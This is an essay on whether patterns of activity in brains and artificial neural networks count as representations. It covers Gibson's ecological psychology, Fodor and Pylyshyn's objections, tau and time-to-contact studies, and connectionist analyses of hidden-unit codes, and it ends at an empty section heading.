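# Whether neural-network activity can count as representation

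## What it means for a neural state to represent something

In cognitive science, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, usually outside the system, and that the system uses as standing for that thing. Psychologists and neuroscientists rely heavily on such states. On the usual account, a person steps out of the way of a cab because seeing it puts her in a state that is about the cab, and her brain uses that state to work out a movement. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes representations as a central but contested posit of the field. Researchers who study artificial neural networks describe the internal states of trained models in much the same way. The dispute is over whether patterns of activity in brains or networks are representations, and what would make them so.

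A good test case is the lateral intraparietal cortex (LIP), an area towards the back of the mammalian brain where some neurons fire differently depending on where an object is. Eliasmith (2003), in *Moving Beyond Metaphors*, simplifies the case to a single number, the object's horizontal position in degrees from the midline, and treats the firing of the whole group as a code for that number. Recordings show that the firing varies with position, but it takes further argument to show that the firing represents position, and people disagree about what that argument must contain.

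### Units, weights and state space

An artificial neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each unit has a numerical activation value, and each connection has a positive or negative weight that determines how strongly one unit's activity raises or lowers another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, a receiving unit multiplies each sender's activation by the weight of the connection and adds the results. Usually it then maps the sum into a fixed range, or stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. Input units receive signals from outside the network, output units deliver the result, and any units in between are hidden units. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

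Take a toy network of three units. Two of them, L and R, respond to an object that lies somewhere between 25 degrees left of the midline and 25 degrees right. Call the object's position p, with left negative, and let the two activations be

a_L = 0.5 − p/50 and a_R = 0.5 + p/50.

An object ten degrees to the right gives a_L = 0.3 and a_R = 0.7. The third unit receives R's activity through a weight of +25 and L's through a weight of −25. If it simply adds these up, its activation x is

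x = 25 × 0.7 − 25 × 0.3 = 10,

which is the object's position in degrees.

The list (0.3, 0.7) is the activation vector of L and R at that moment. If a_L is plotted on one axis and a_R on the other, every possible state of the pair is a point in a square, called the pair's state space. As a single object moves from far left to far right, the point moves along the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and never leaves it. Two objects at once might move the point off the diagonal by driving both units to 0.7, and the third unit would then have an activation of 0, exactly as it does for one object straight ahead. Likewise, a layer of a thousand units has a thousand-dimensional state space.

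### States that change over time

The toy network has no memory, since the same input always produces the same activations. Short-term memory requires recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into it, and then one needs a way to describe how the state changes from moment to moment. A state variable is a quantity inside a system whose present value, with the input, fixes how the system changes next. Eliasmith's simplest model of LIP has one state variable, the encoded position x, and one equation:

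dx/dt = u(t).

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes and u(t) is the input at time t. An input of 5 degrees per second that lasts two seconds takes x from 0 to 10 degrees. When the input stops, u is 0, so dx/dt is 0 and x stays at 10 degrees. Engineers call this an integrator because it adds up its input over time.

A leaky version, by contrast, follows dx/dt = u(t) − x/τ, where u(t) is the input and τ is a time constant. If τ is 0.1 seconds and there is no input, x falls from 10 to about 3.7 in 0.1 seconds and to about 0.5 in 0.3 seconds. The leaky system responds to the object while the signal lasts but keeps almost no trace of it soon afterwards.

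So far the object has acted on the neurons and nothing has gone back the other way. Now suppose that the animal turns its head towards the object at a speed proportional to x. Turning right brings an object on the right closer to the midline, so p (measured from the head) shrinks as the head turns, and the change in p changes x in turn:

dp/dt = −kx and dx/dt = (p − x)/τ,

where k is a positive constant that sets how briskly the head responds. This is coupling: a continuous mutual influence in which each system's rate of change depends on the other's state.

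A state is decoupled when it continues to guide behaviour even though the thing it concerns is absent or no longer sensed. LIP neurons seem to be an example. In the experiments Eliasmith draws on, an animal sees a brief stimulus and has to wait for a "go" signal, and the neurons keep responding throughout the wait. The integrator reproduces this sustained response, but the leaky system does not.

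### Correlation, use and content

Three claims about the object-position neurons are easy to confuse. The first is that their activity correlates with the object's position. The second is that the animal uses this activity to guide its behavior. The third and strongest is that the activity has content about the object that can be true or false.

Correlation is the easiest to show. An experimenter moves the object, records the neurons and checks that she can estimate the object's position from the firing, which is called decoding. In some research this is enough to count as representation. In *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a working conception common in machine learning, on which any state that carries information about a thing represents it. They don't think this conception is mistaken,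 but they think it suits only some purposes. It is very permissive, since by this standard a person's heart rate represents her excitement. Correlation is also symmetric. If the firing carries information about the object's position, the position carries just as much about the firing, yet nobody wants to say that the object represents the neurons. The same firing will also correlate with other things, such as where the object's image falls on the retina.

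Information can also be present in a form that the rest of the system can't easily use. The signals that leave the retina carry information about which object is in view, but they need much more processing before a simple readout could recover it. Later stages can only preserve or lose the information about the object that the retina sends them, but they can put it in a more convenient format. A common test of format is whether a weighted sum of activities, like the one the third unit of the toy network computes, recovers the quantity. If the object-position neurons pass this test, the animal could use their activity, but the test doesn't show whether it does.

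To find out whether the activity guides behaviour, the experimenter has to intervene by changing the internal state and observing what changes downstream. With the object on the animal's left, she stimulates the neurons into the pattern that normally occurs when the object is ten degrees to the right. If the animal reaches right, the activity guides its behaviour. If it still reaches left, something else in the brain is probably guiding the reach. Baker and colleagues cite real experiments of this kind. Interventions on MT, a motion-sensitive visual area, alter monkeys' decisions about which way a field of dots is drifting, and electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, makes people see something face-like. Tree rings, which Martínez discusses, are different because an onlooker can learn a tree's age from them but no part of the tree uses them.

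Causal influence on behaviour is not enough to make something a representation. A stroke can change how an animal catches prey without representing anything. Even when a neural state seems to have the right kind of influence to count as a representation, that influence may not determine what the state represents. Biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the frog's strike at prey. Researchers still disagree about whether its activity represents food or just small moving objects.

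A representation's content is what it conveys about the thing it stands for, and its vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries that content. The vehicle is the firing pattern in the example and the vector (0.3, 0.7) in the toy network. A candidate content is that the object is ten degrees to the right. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, explains content in terms of a satisfaction condition, the condition under which the state represents accurately. She adds that a representation has its effects because of its vehicle, which here means that the spikes move the arm, whatever their content.

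Content adds a standard of correctness. If the neurons' activity has the content that the object is on the right, and the object is on the left, the activity misrepresents where the object is. Correlation alone can't establish such an error. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so that at first she reaches left for an object on her right. In the toy network, an object at +10 would now produce the vector (0.7, 0.3) and an x of −10 every time. An observer who knew about the prisms could decode the position as well as before, and the statistics would not show that the activity was mistaken.

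Defining a state's content as whatever causes it also fails, because the state could then never be wrong. Martínez describes a state that is caused both by a red wall and by a white wall under a hidden red lamp. On the causal rule, the state means "red wall, or white wall in red light", which is true of both walls. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The same rule would give the prism wearer's state the content "on the left, or on the right and seen through prisms", so she could never be wrong about where anything was.

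The prism wearer's error may not lie in a false representation. Baker and colleagues point out that her visual system preserves information about position fairly well, so one could instead blame later stages for misusing a good state. Choosing between these descriptions requires an account of what fixes a state's content, and candidates range from the state's biological function to the purposes of the scientist explaining it. The memory case seems more straightforward. If the object moves to the left during the wait while x stays at 10, the animal reaches right and grasps nothing, so the activity seems to have been false by then.

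Researchers don't all mean the same thing by "representation." At a computational neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster whether they thought of representation in terms of information, usability or causal use, and which of these they relied on in their published work. Some thought of representation in a more demanding sense than the one they used in their publications, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was informal and the group small and self-selected, but the result suggests that a published claim about representation may rest on a weaker criterion than its author has in mind.

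### Four positions

On the symbolic, or classical, view, cognition works like a program on a digital computer, transforming strings of symbols according to rules. These symbols are the representations. Complex symbols have constituent structure, meaning that they contain parts that affect how the system processes the whole.

Connectionists hold that cognition consists of graded changes in activity across a network of units, and that the network's weights store what it has learned. They generally identify representations with patterns of activation, but disagree about whether such networks replace symbol processing or implement it.

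Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, defended the claim that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical alternative to the computational view. Proponents of this dynamical position explain behaviour through equations for change over time and through the coupling of brain, body and surroundings, and many doubt that such explanations need representations.

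Ecological psychologists, who follow James J. Gibson, hold that ambient light and sound contain ecological information, which is structure lawfully tied to the surroundings. In their view, a moving animal can become attuned to this information and directly perceive affordances, without internal computation. Affordances are opportunities for action, such as a chance to sit on a bench. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses that this tradition treats them as features of the environment, not as mental representations.

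### Why the answer matters

Two accounts could explain how a fielder catches a ball. She might estimate the ball's initial position and acceleration, compute where it will land, and run there. Alternatively, as Martínez describes, she might run so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity, which will bring her to it without any prediction of the landing point. The two accounts posit different processes in her head, and they should lead to different predictions of her behavior if, say, the ball disappears from view halfway. It is unclear how many other abilities the second kind of account can explain. The hard cases are abilities that philosophers call "representation-hungry", which involve things that are distant, abstract or non-existent. For example, when a mouse's place cells (neurons whose firing normally goes with particular locations) fire in a sequence that matches a route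 it has never taken, there is no present stimulus for the activity to be coupled to.

A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Suppose a probe can tell whether a sentence that a language model is processing concerns the past or the future. This shows that the activations correlate with the property in a form that is easy to read out, but the model may not use that information. Baker and colleagues hold that, to claim it does, researchers need evidence that intervening on the state predictably changes the model's output. Such evidence is easier to get from an artificial network than from a brain, because researchers can inspect and alter every activation. In this example, they could push the activations towards "past" and check whether the model's verbs shift to the past tense.

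Whether a network uses the information it carries matters to anyone who wants to explain or correct a model's answer, since unused information will help with neither. Whether the network's states have content matters when explaining errors. If a probe trained to detect the time a sentence refers to outputs "past" for a sentence about next year, the probe may have decoded the network's activity incorrectly, or the network may have misrepresented the sentence. The second explanation is possible only if the network's states have content.

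## Gibson's case for perception without internal representations, 1950 to 1981

James J. Gibson, an American psychologist, argued for about thirty years that animals can see without internal representations. Most theorists of vision have concluded otherwise, because the image on the back of the eye is flat and many different scenes could have produced it. A small disc nearby, for example, can cast the same outline as a large disc far away. These theorists hold that the brain must supply what the image lacks, by drawing on memory or on assumptions about how the world usually is, and that the result is an internal representation of the scene. Gibson rejected the premise that animals see by means of still images. He thought a proper description of the light around them would show that they don't need a representation to see.

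Gibson came gradually to the view that perception needs no internal representations. In *The Perception of the Visual World* (1950), he still treated perception as a response to stimuli, though he looked for them in larger patterns such as gradients of texture. By *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he had rejected that idea and described perceiving as something a whole animal does while it explores. According to Mace, a psychologist who defended the approach, its central claim is that perception of the environment is direct, with no images or representations in between.

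### What the light offers

Light reaches any point in a furnished room from every direction, and it differs from one direction to the next because it has bounced off different surfaces. Gibson called this arrangement the ambient optic array. Segundo-Ortin, Heras-Escribano and Raja (2019), in *Ecological psychology is radical enough*, use one of Gibson's examples to distinguish the light from its structure. If dense fog fills a lit room, light still stimulates the retina of a person standing there. But the light no longer differs according to the surfaces around her, so it gives her no ecological information and she can't see the walls or the furniture.

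When an observer moves in a clear room, the optic array changes in a regular way. Its texture streams outwards from the point she is heading for as she walks forwards, and inwards as she backs away. In 1973, Lishman and Lee tested the effect of this flow by having people walk forwards in a room whose walls and ceiling moved in the same direction but faster. This produced the flow normally seen when walking backwards, and the walkers reported moving backwards.

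Some properties of the array stay the same while the rest changes, and Gibson called these invariants. A box one paving stone wide hides one stone's width of pavement wherever it stands, although its image shrinks with distance. Other useful patterns exist only while the array is changing. Gibson emphasized an experiment by Kaplan in which part of a random texture was progressively deleted. Observers reported seeing the edge of a sheet with another surface behind it.

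Gibson held that animals pick up such patterns with a whole perceptual system, not with the eye alone. In sight, this system consists of two eyes in a mobile head on a body that can walk round things, and it adjusts itself until the information is clear. He sometimes said that the system "resonates" to information, much as a radio responds to the station it is tuned to without interpreting the broadcast. On his account, animals mainly perceive affordances in this way. He claimed that an infant notices what an object affords before noticing its colour or form as such.

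### Two arguments against inner pictures

Gibson's main argument can be put as follows.

1. An animal normally samples a changing optic array by moving, and is not limited to a still image.
2. In natural surroundings, some properties of the changing array occur only when the surroundings are a certain way. In Gibson's terms, they *specify* the surroundings.
3. Perceptual systems can detect those properties.
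4. An animal that detects a property which specifies its surroundings has no need to reconstruct them.

So perceiving the surroundings requires no internal reconstruction.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 2 has to be established case by case, and the best results hold only under certain conditions. Shimon Ullman, a vision scientist and a critic of Gibson, showed that the changing image of a moving object can determine its three-dimensional shape if the visual system can match points from one moment to the next and the object is rigid (a stone, for example, but not a jellyfish). Premise 4 is the one that divided Gibson from his critics in 1981.

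His other argument is against the idea that seeing a tree consists in having a picture of it in the brain. A picture is useful only to someone who looks at it, so there would have to be a little observer inside the head. If that observer needs a picture too, the explanation never ends. If it doesn't, then some seeing happens without pictures, and it is unclear why the person couldn't see the tree that way too.

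I think this argument works against pictures that need a viewer but not against representations in general. In the head-turning model described earlier, a state variable x encodes an object's position and sets the speed of the turn without anything looking at x. A defender of representations can say that representations are only ever "read" in this way, but she must then explain why x represents the position and isn't merely a link in a causal chain.

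### Time to contact

The clearest case of a useful quantity available in the light is the time left before a collision. Suppose that an object of width S is approaching head-on at a constant speed v, and that its present distance is Z. As long as the angle it takes up in the optic array is small, that angle in radians is about

θ = S/Z.

As the distance shrinks, the angle grows at the rate

dθ/dt = Sv/Z².

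Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

θ/(dθ/dt) = Z/v,

which is the time to contact. The width has cancelled out. David Lee, a psychologist who applied the ratio to drivers' braking in 1976, called it tau.

An object 1 m wide, 20 m away and approaching at 10 m/s takes up about 0.05 radians of an observer's visual field and expands at about 0.025 radians per second. Dividing the first value by the second gives 2 seconds, which is also the time the object will take to arrive (20 m divided by 10 m/s). An object 2 m wide, 40 m away and approaching at 20 m/s produces the same two values. An observer who had only these values couldn't work out the distance or speed of either object, but she could still get out of the way of both in time.

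This undermines the assumption that an animal must estimate distance and speed before it can time an action. It doesn't show that the animal has no relevant internal states, because something in its nervous system has to respond to the ratio, and that response will carry information about time to contact.

Whether animals use tau is a separate question. Lee and Reddish filmed gannets diving for fish and published their analysis in 1981. Gannets have to fold their wings just before they hit the water, because wings still spread at impact could break. A diving bird accelerates, so tau slightly overestimates the time it has left. A bird that drops from rest and folds its wings when tau falls to 0.61 seconds would fold them about 0.52 seconds before impact in a dive from 20 m, and about 0.44 seconds before impact in a dive from 5 m. A bird that folded its wings at a fixed height would instead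 have less time to spare in the higher dive. Lee and Reddish found that birds on longer dives folded their wings longer before impact, as the tau rule predicts. However, they could not alter what the birds saw, so the support is indirect.

In a study published in 1991, Savelsbergh, Whiting and Bootsma had participants catch luminous balls in the dark. Two balls kept a constant diameter, one of 5.5 cm and one of 7.5 cm, while a third deflated from 7.5 to 5.5 cm in flight. Deflation slows the expansion of the image, so tau overestimates the time to contact. For instance, a ball half a second away whose diameter is shrinking by 20 per cent per second has a tau of about 0.56 seconds. Participants closed their hands later on the deflating ball, so expansion influenced them. But the delay was smaller than one would expect if tau alone controlled the catch, as critics such as Wann argued in the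 1990s.

Other results fit Gibson's theory less well. In a study published in 1991, DeLucia showed people simulations in which a small near object and a large far one both approached, with the small one due to arrive first. Observers often judged that the large one would arrive first. The displays contained the ratio that specifies arrival time, but the observers were influenced by size, which does not specify it. Rushton and Wann found in 1999 that people catching virtual balls combine the expansion of the image with the difference between the two eyes' views, and give more weight to whichever signals the earlier arrival.

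Recordings from single cells are mixed too. Wang and Frost reported in 1992 that some cells in the pigeon's brain start firing at a roughly fixed time before a simulated collision, whatever the object's size or speed, as a tau detector would. In the locust, Hatsopoulos, Gabbiani and Laurent found in 1995 that one neuron's firing is better described by the expansion rate multiplied by a factor that falls exponentially as the image grows. This product peaks at a fixed delay after the image reaches a certain angular size, so the warning comes earlier for larger or slower objects. Tau seems to be one of several quantities that animals use. This shows that useful information of Gibson's kind exists, but not that animals rely on specifying information whenever it is available.

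### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objections

The most thorough attack on Gibson came two years after his last book, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *How direct is visual perception?* (1981). The paper defended what they called the Establishment view, that perception is a kind of inference over mental representations.

Fodor and Pylyshyn began by asking what "pickup" and "invariant" rule out. All shoes share the property of being a shoe, so one could say that people recognise a shoe by picking up that property. Likewise, one could say that the art historian Bernard Berenson, who could recognise a genuine Leonardo at a glance, picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. Such an answer is available for anything people can recognise, and it explains nothing about how they do it.

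Gibson therefore needed some limit on what animals can pick up, and Fodor and Pylyshyn tried several on his behalf. If animals pick up only properties that figure in laws about light, the limit excludes most affordances, because being edible, for example, doesn't give things a common effect on light. If animals pick up whatever the whole perceptual system can respond to, the limit admits even properties such as being a shoe or being a painting by Leonardo. I think the objection succeeds against Gibson's text. It has less force against a worked case such as tau, where the theorist names the optical property, derives what it specifies and makes a testable claim about whether the animal uses it.

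Fodor and Pylyshyn's second objection concerns the step from light to "layout", the arrangement of surfaces. They argued that by "information" Gibson meant only correlation, which is symmetrical. To find out whether perception depends on the light or the layout, one has to break the correlation. People see an object when a hologram reproduces its light without the object, and they see nothing when the lamp is switched off, even though the object is still there. So the visual system detects light. But detecting that the light is a certain way is a different state of mind from perceiving that the surroundings are a certain way, and something must lead from the first to the second. They held that inference was the only process anyone had proposed for this.

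The experiment with the hologram and the lamp shows that seeing the surroundings depends on light, which Gibson never denied. Whether the step from light to surroundings is an inference depends on what perception produces. If it produces a belief about the surroundings, the step looks much like inference, because it goes from evidence to belief. But a gannet could fold its wings because certain cells fire when tau reaches some value, without having any belief about light to serve as a premise. Some process must connect the cells to the wings, but calling it inference adds little unless it has other marks of inference, such as sensitivity to what else the bird knows.

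The third objection is that the light or sound that causes a perception is often not enough to establish what is there. In an experiment Warren published in 1970, listeners heard a recording of a word such as "determine" with one speech sound cut out and a cough spliced into the gap. They heard the whole word, with a cough in the background. With the same cough, listeners could hear a "t" in one word and a "k" in another. Gibson usually replied to such cases that a longer or richer sample would remove the ambiguity. That may be true, but the listener has already heard the "t", and a theory of perception has to explain why. The critics seem to me clearly right here, since what the listener heard went beyond the sound that reached her and depended on which words she knew.

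Fodor and Pylyshyn also gave the example of Smith, a sailor lost at sea on a foggy evening. The sky clears and he sees the Pole Star. If he sees it as the Pole Star, he knows roughly which way to steer, but if he takes it for a firefly, he is as lost as before. The star and its light are the same in both cases, so neither can explain why he acts differently. The Establishment explains this by saying that Smith represents the star differently in the two cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that theorists disagreed intensely about how such representations get their content, but argued that Gibson had no alternative explanation.

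They also conceded to Gibson that the basic inputs to vision are an empirical question. Earlier theorists had assumed that vision starts from brightness values at single points and instants, and so must use memory to detect change. But a speedometer responds to a rate of change without storing and comparing two positions, and a visual system might likewise detect the flow of texture, or perhaps tau, as a basic input.

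### Laws at the ecological scale

Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied in the same journal in 1981. They answered the charge of triviality by restricting the word "perceive". On their proposal, an animal perceives a property of a thing only if a law ties that property to a unique pattern in the light or some other medium, the thing is present, the pattern is available to the animal, and the animal detects it. When no such law holds, the animal may judge or infer that the thing has the property, but it doesn't perceive the property.

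Their main example is the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs plant stems just before the tide covers the ground. Stems of a certain height and firmness can support a climbing snail, and an upright, opaque surface of the right proportions structures light in a characteristic way. If both connections are lawful for this snail in its habitat, it detects something climbable by detecting the optical pattern, and needs no concept of climbing.

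A critic might object that the same stems are also obstacles, so the light can't specify one property rather than the other. The reply uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's argument that laws relate properties, not classes of things. It is a law that diamonds have a refractive index of 2.419. Even if all the diamonds in the world, and nothing else, came from one kind of rock, it would not be a law that things from that rock have that index. So two properties can belong to exactly the same stems and still have different lawful connections with light.

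This answers the charge that ecological laws are impossible in principle, but it doesn't establish any particular law. The four authors offered only an educated guess about which feature of the stems matters to the snail, and they didn't describe the optical pattern that would specify it. Their answer also doesn't explain why a snail steers round a stem at low tide and climbs it when the water comes in. The touch of the water may be enough to switch the behaviour. In that case the snail still needs no concept, but the explanation involves the snail's condition as well as the light.

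The restriction also narrows what the theory can explain. The four authors said that "shoe" doesn't name an affordance, and they accepted that inference has a place in cognitive life. This answers the Berenson example, but it concedes the sailor's recognition of the Pole Star to their opponents. Gibson had claimed that his approach implied "a new theory of cognition in general", and the reply doesn't provide one.

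Ecological theorists also argued that an inference from light to surroundings needs premises about light, hypotheses about surroundings and some knowledge of how the two are connected. If the animal inferred those hypotheses, it must have had earlier ones, and so on without end. They accused the Establishment of taking out a loan of intelligence that science could never repay, an image associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. I don't find this argument decisive, because natural selection can favour animals whose nervous systems connect a pattern of light with a useful response, even if no ancestor inferred the connection. The ecological theorist must explain in much the same way how snails became attuned to stems.

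### Illusions and error

If perception is direct, it is hard to see how it can go wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn posed this as a dilemma about whether "directly perceiving that something is edible" requires that it be edible. If it does, a person who misperceives a toadstool as edible is not directly perceiving that it is edible, and what they are doing needs a separate explanation. If it doesn't, we still need to explain the error. Gibsonians often said that misperception is a failure to pick up enough information, as when a bird flies into a window. But the same light may be enough for a person to detect the window, because the person knows more about windows.

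Turvey and his colleagues replied that perception is never in error. A straight stick half in water looks bent because water refracts light, and it would be strange if it looked any other way. Sharks find buried flatfish by their electric fields. When the biologist Adrianus Kalmijn buried a pair of electrodes and reproduced the field, sharks dug at the spot and left when they found no food. Turvey and his colleagues argued that the shark did what it should. In its habitat, they said, a law of nature links such a field to edible prey, so detecting the field and taking the thing to be edible are a single state.

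The ecological side has a fair point about the stick that looks bent in water, since refraction explains the appearance without any faulty inference. The shark is a harder case because it detects an electric field, which accompanies food only when nobody interferes. Kalmijn used electrodes to produce the field without the food. If the shark's state concerns only the field, the shark made no mistake, but it also didn't perceive food. If it took the electrodes to be edible, it was mistaken, and that implies a standard of correctness, which is the mark of content. I don't think the ecological side can say that the shark takes something to be edible and also deny that it could be mistaken.

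In their reply, Turvey and his colleagues treated geometric illusions differently. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins at their ends point in opposite directions. They suggested that the visual system might measure distances across the whole figure, while a ruler measures each line separately, so the two methods give different results without either being wrong. This is worth testing, but someone who has to cut a plank to match one of the lines and cuts it too long has still made an error.

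Philosophers have used illusions to argue against direct realism, the view that we perceive the world itself and not some inner stand-in for it. Favela and Chemero (2016) argued that this problem dissolves once we see perception as an engagement between a creature's actions and the affordances around it. This may well protect direct realism, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had explicitly set such philosophical questions aside and noted that a theory of perceptual inference is compatible with realism. They wanted to know what causes misperception, and one can be a direct realist without having an answer.

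### Does ecological information have content?

More recently, radical enactivists have criticized Gibson's followers, though they share their distrust of representation. Led by the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, radical enactivists hold that the basic forms of cognition involve no content. They worry that Gibsonians who describe light as containing information *about* the surroundings have merely moved content from the head into the world.

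Hutto and Myin argue that covariation is not content. Tree rings, for example, covary with a tree's age, but they are neither true nor false. The Hard Problem of Content is Hutto and Myin's name for the task of explaining, in natural-scientific terms, how content arises from covariation. If ecological information has content, Gibsonians face this problem just as representationalists do.

Enactivists and their allies have proposed two solutions. Van Dijk and colleagues suggested that patterns in the optic array become information about something only when an animal uses them. Myin appealed instead to the animal's history. An animal that has acted successfully on things of a certain kind becomes sensitive to their features, and that history explains its present response without assuming that the features specify an affordance.

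Segundo-Ortin and colleagues argue that ecological psychology needs neither repair. When Gibsonians say that a pattern specifies a surface, they mean that the two covary lawfully. When they call the pattern meaningful, they mean that it allows an animal to act in a certain way, which doesn't involve truth or reference. Information of this kind belongs to an animal and its environment together, so it isn't a set of messages in the world to be read.

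This seems to me a good defence against the charge of hidden content, because we can derive that tau equals the time to contact in the conditions described above without assuming that the light represents anything. But the defence revives an objection that Fodor and Pylyshyn made in 1981. They noted that "about" is a semantic word, and argued that Gibson's correlations couldn't explain how an animal comes to take the light as a sign of anything. Gibsonians can answer that an animal needn't do this to control its own movements, and that may be right for a gannet folding its wings. It isn't enough for the sailor who mistakes the Pole Star for a firefly, because the error lies in what he takes the light to be a sign of.

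## Reading content from patterns of activation, from 1986

Fodor and Pylyshyn had left open where representations like the lost sailor's get their content. A few years later, connectionists could examine a new kind of internal state, the activity of hidden units in networks that had learned a task.

A network without hidden units maps its inputs straight to its outputs. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that such a network has no internal representation and must rely on the coding the outside world provides. Hidden units let the network recode its inputs. Back-propagation trains the network by calculating how much each weight contributes to the output error and changing the weights to reduce that error. Connectionists called the resulting codes internal representations. On this usage, almost any trained hidden layer represents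 something, but what it represents is a separate question.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted local codes, which give each thing its own unit, with distributed representations, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. The main attraction of distributed representations is generalisation. If the patterns for robins and sparrows are similar, changing the weights to store a fact about robins will also affect how the network responds to sparrows. In most early demonstrations the experimenter had chosen suitably similar patterns by hand, so the network's good generalisation was not very surprising.

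### Hinton's family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) wanted a network to find the patterns itself. He used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The trees contain 104 instances of twelve relationships, such as father and aunt. The network's input is a person and a relationship, and its output should be everyone who fits. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it should turn on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

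The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship, so all pairs of people are equally similar at the input. The 24 person units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both groups of six feed a central layer of twelve, which connects through six more units to the 24 output units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 instances and kept the other four for testing.

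After 1,500 passes through the examples, Hinton looked at the weights from the 24 people to their six hidden units. One unit responded mainly to whether the person was English or Italian. Another responded to the person's generation and was moderately active for the middle one. A third responded to the branch of the family. The input codes contained none of these groupings. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (aunts are women). Most of the six units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position in the other family tree, and the network could apply what it learned about one family to the other.

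Hinton trained the network twice, starting from different random weights. It got all four test cases right the first time and three the second. A method that only linked particular input people to particular output people would have done badly, because each test person had appeared in training only with other answers.

This is good evidence that the network uses the groupings, because information about the first person can reach the output only through those six units. Hinton also shrank every weight slightly after each update, so a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. He didn't run the more direct test of changing a unit's activity to see which answers changed.

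The evidence is weaker on what the units represent. Colin and Charlotte, the youngest generation of the English tree, are also its only unmarried members, and the same is true of their Italian counterparts. Activity that distinguishes the youngest generation therefore distinguishes the unmarried people equally well. Hinton proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active, to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what "old" means. Such a list shows how the unit divides the people but leaves readers to interpret the division.

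### Content as position

Researchers can inspect six hidden units one at a time, but they need a way to summarize larger layers. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network called NETtalk to pronounce English text. They recorded the hidden layer's activation vectors and used cluster analysis, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the closest vectors or groups of vectors. *How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) reports that the tree put the hard "c" next to "k" and that its top branches separated vowels from consonants. These groupings match the similarities people hear in speech.

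The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of content on results like this. On his view, which critics named state-space semantics, a concept is a point or region in a network's state space, and its content depends on its position relative to other concepts. A hidden-layer pattern would stand for a "k" sound because it lies near the pattern for hard "c", further from the one for "m" and further still from those for the vowels. Some psychological evidence supports the theory. For instance, related words speed up each other's recognition, and people largely agree about which things are similar, as one would expect if they had similar state spaces.

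Jerry Fodor, who had attacked Gibson in 1981, and fellow philosopher Ernest Lepore objected to this theory in a 1992 book. Churchland had said that two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. Fodor and Lepore replied that two people have the same space only if its dimensions mean the same thing for both of them. If one of your dimensions is "sweet" and the corresponding one of mine is "expensive", our both having a point at 0.8 doesn't show that our concepts are similar. So Churchland would need to explain what makes two dimensions the same in meaning before he could explain what makes two concepts similar in meaning.

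The problem looks worse in neural networks. If one network has three hidden units and another has seven, their patterns of activation have different numbers of dimensions. Even two networks with the same number of units usually end up with different weights, so the fourth unit in one has no particular connection with the fourth unit in the other. There is therefore no common space in which to compare the position of "k" in the two networks.

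### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that content depends on relations between points, and denied that comparing those relations requires a common space. They proposed to compare distances within each network. Take two imaginary networks that respond to the same three colour samples:

| Input | Network A, two hidden units | Network B, three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) |
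| orange | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7, 0.3) |
| blue | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) |

The two networks have different numbers of coordinates, and the values have nothing obvious in common. But in both networks red is 0.3 from orange and 0.6 from blue, and orange is about 0.67 from blue, so the three points form the same triangle. In network B, for instance, red and orange differ by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three units, which gives a distance of √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.3.

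With m inputs, each network has m(m − 1)/2 such distances. Laakso and Cottrell's measure is the correlation between the two networks' lists of distances, which is 1 in this example. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole set of points does not change the distances, and doubling every distance in one network does not change the correlation.

They tested this on 627 colour samples, each described by light readings at several wavelengths. Networks had to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each "species" of network received the samples in a different code. One code used twelve readings as decimals, another wrote them in binary, and a third spread each reading over five units. The fourth, "sequential" code gave only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units each, starting from different random weights.

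Hidden-layer correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same input code. They were above 0.8 across the decimal, binary and spread-out codes, and somewhat lower for comparisons with the sequential code. Some of this agreement was already present in the inputs, since the distances among the decimal inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 with the distances among the spread-out inputs. But the binary input distances correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the other two codes, so training seems to have made the networks more alike.

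In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn. The hidden layers of networks with three to ten units had an average correlation of 0.934 with those of others trained on the same code, although their correlation with the inputs was only 0.23 for decimal readings and 0.33 for the sequential code. This answers the worry about different numbers of units. But across the two codes, the hidden layers correlated at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training, and they may be right. Either way, the low correlation suggests that two networks can learn to apply the same five colour words without arranging the colours in the same way.

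### Fodor and Lepore's answer

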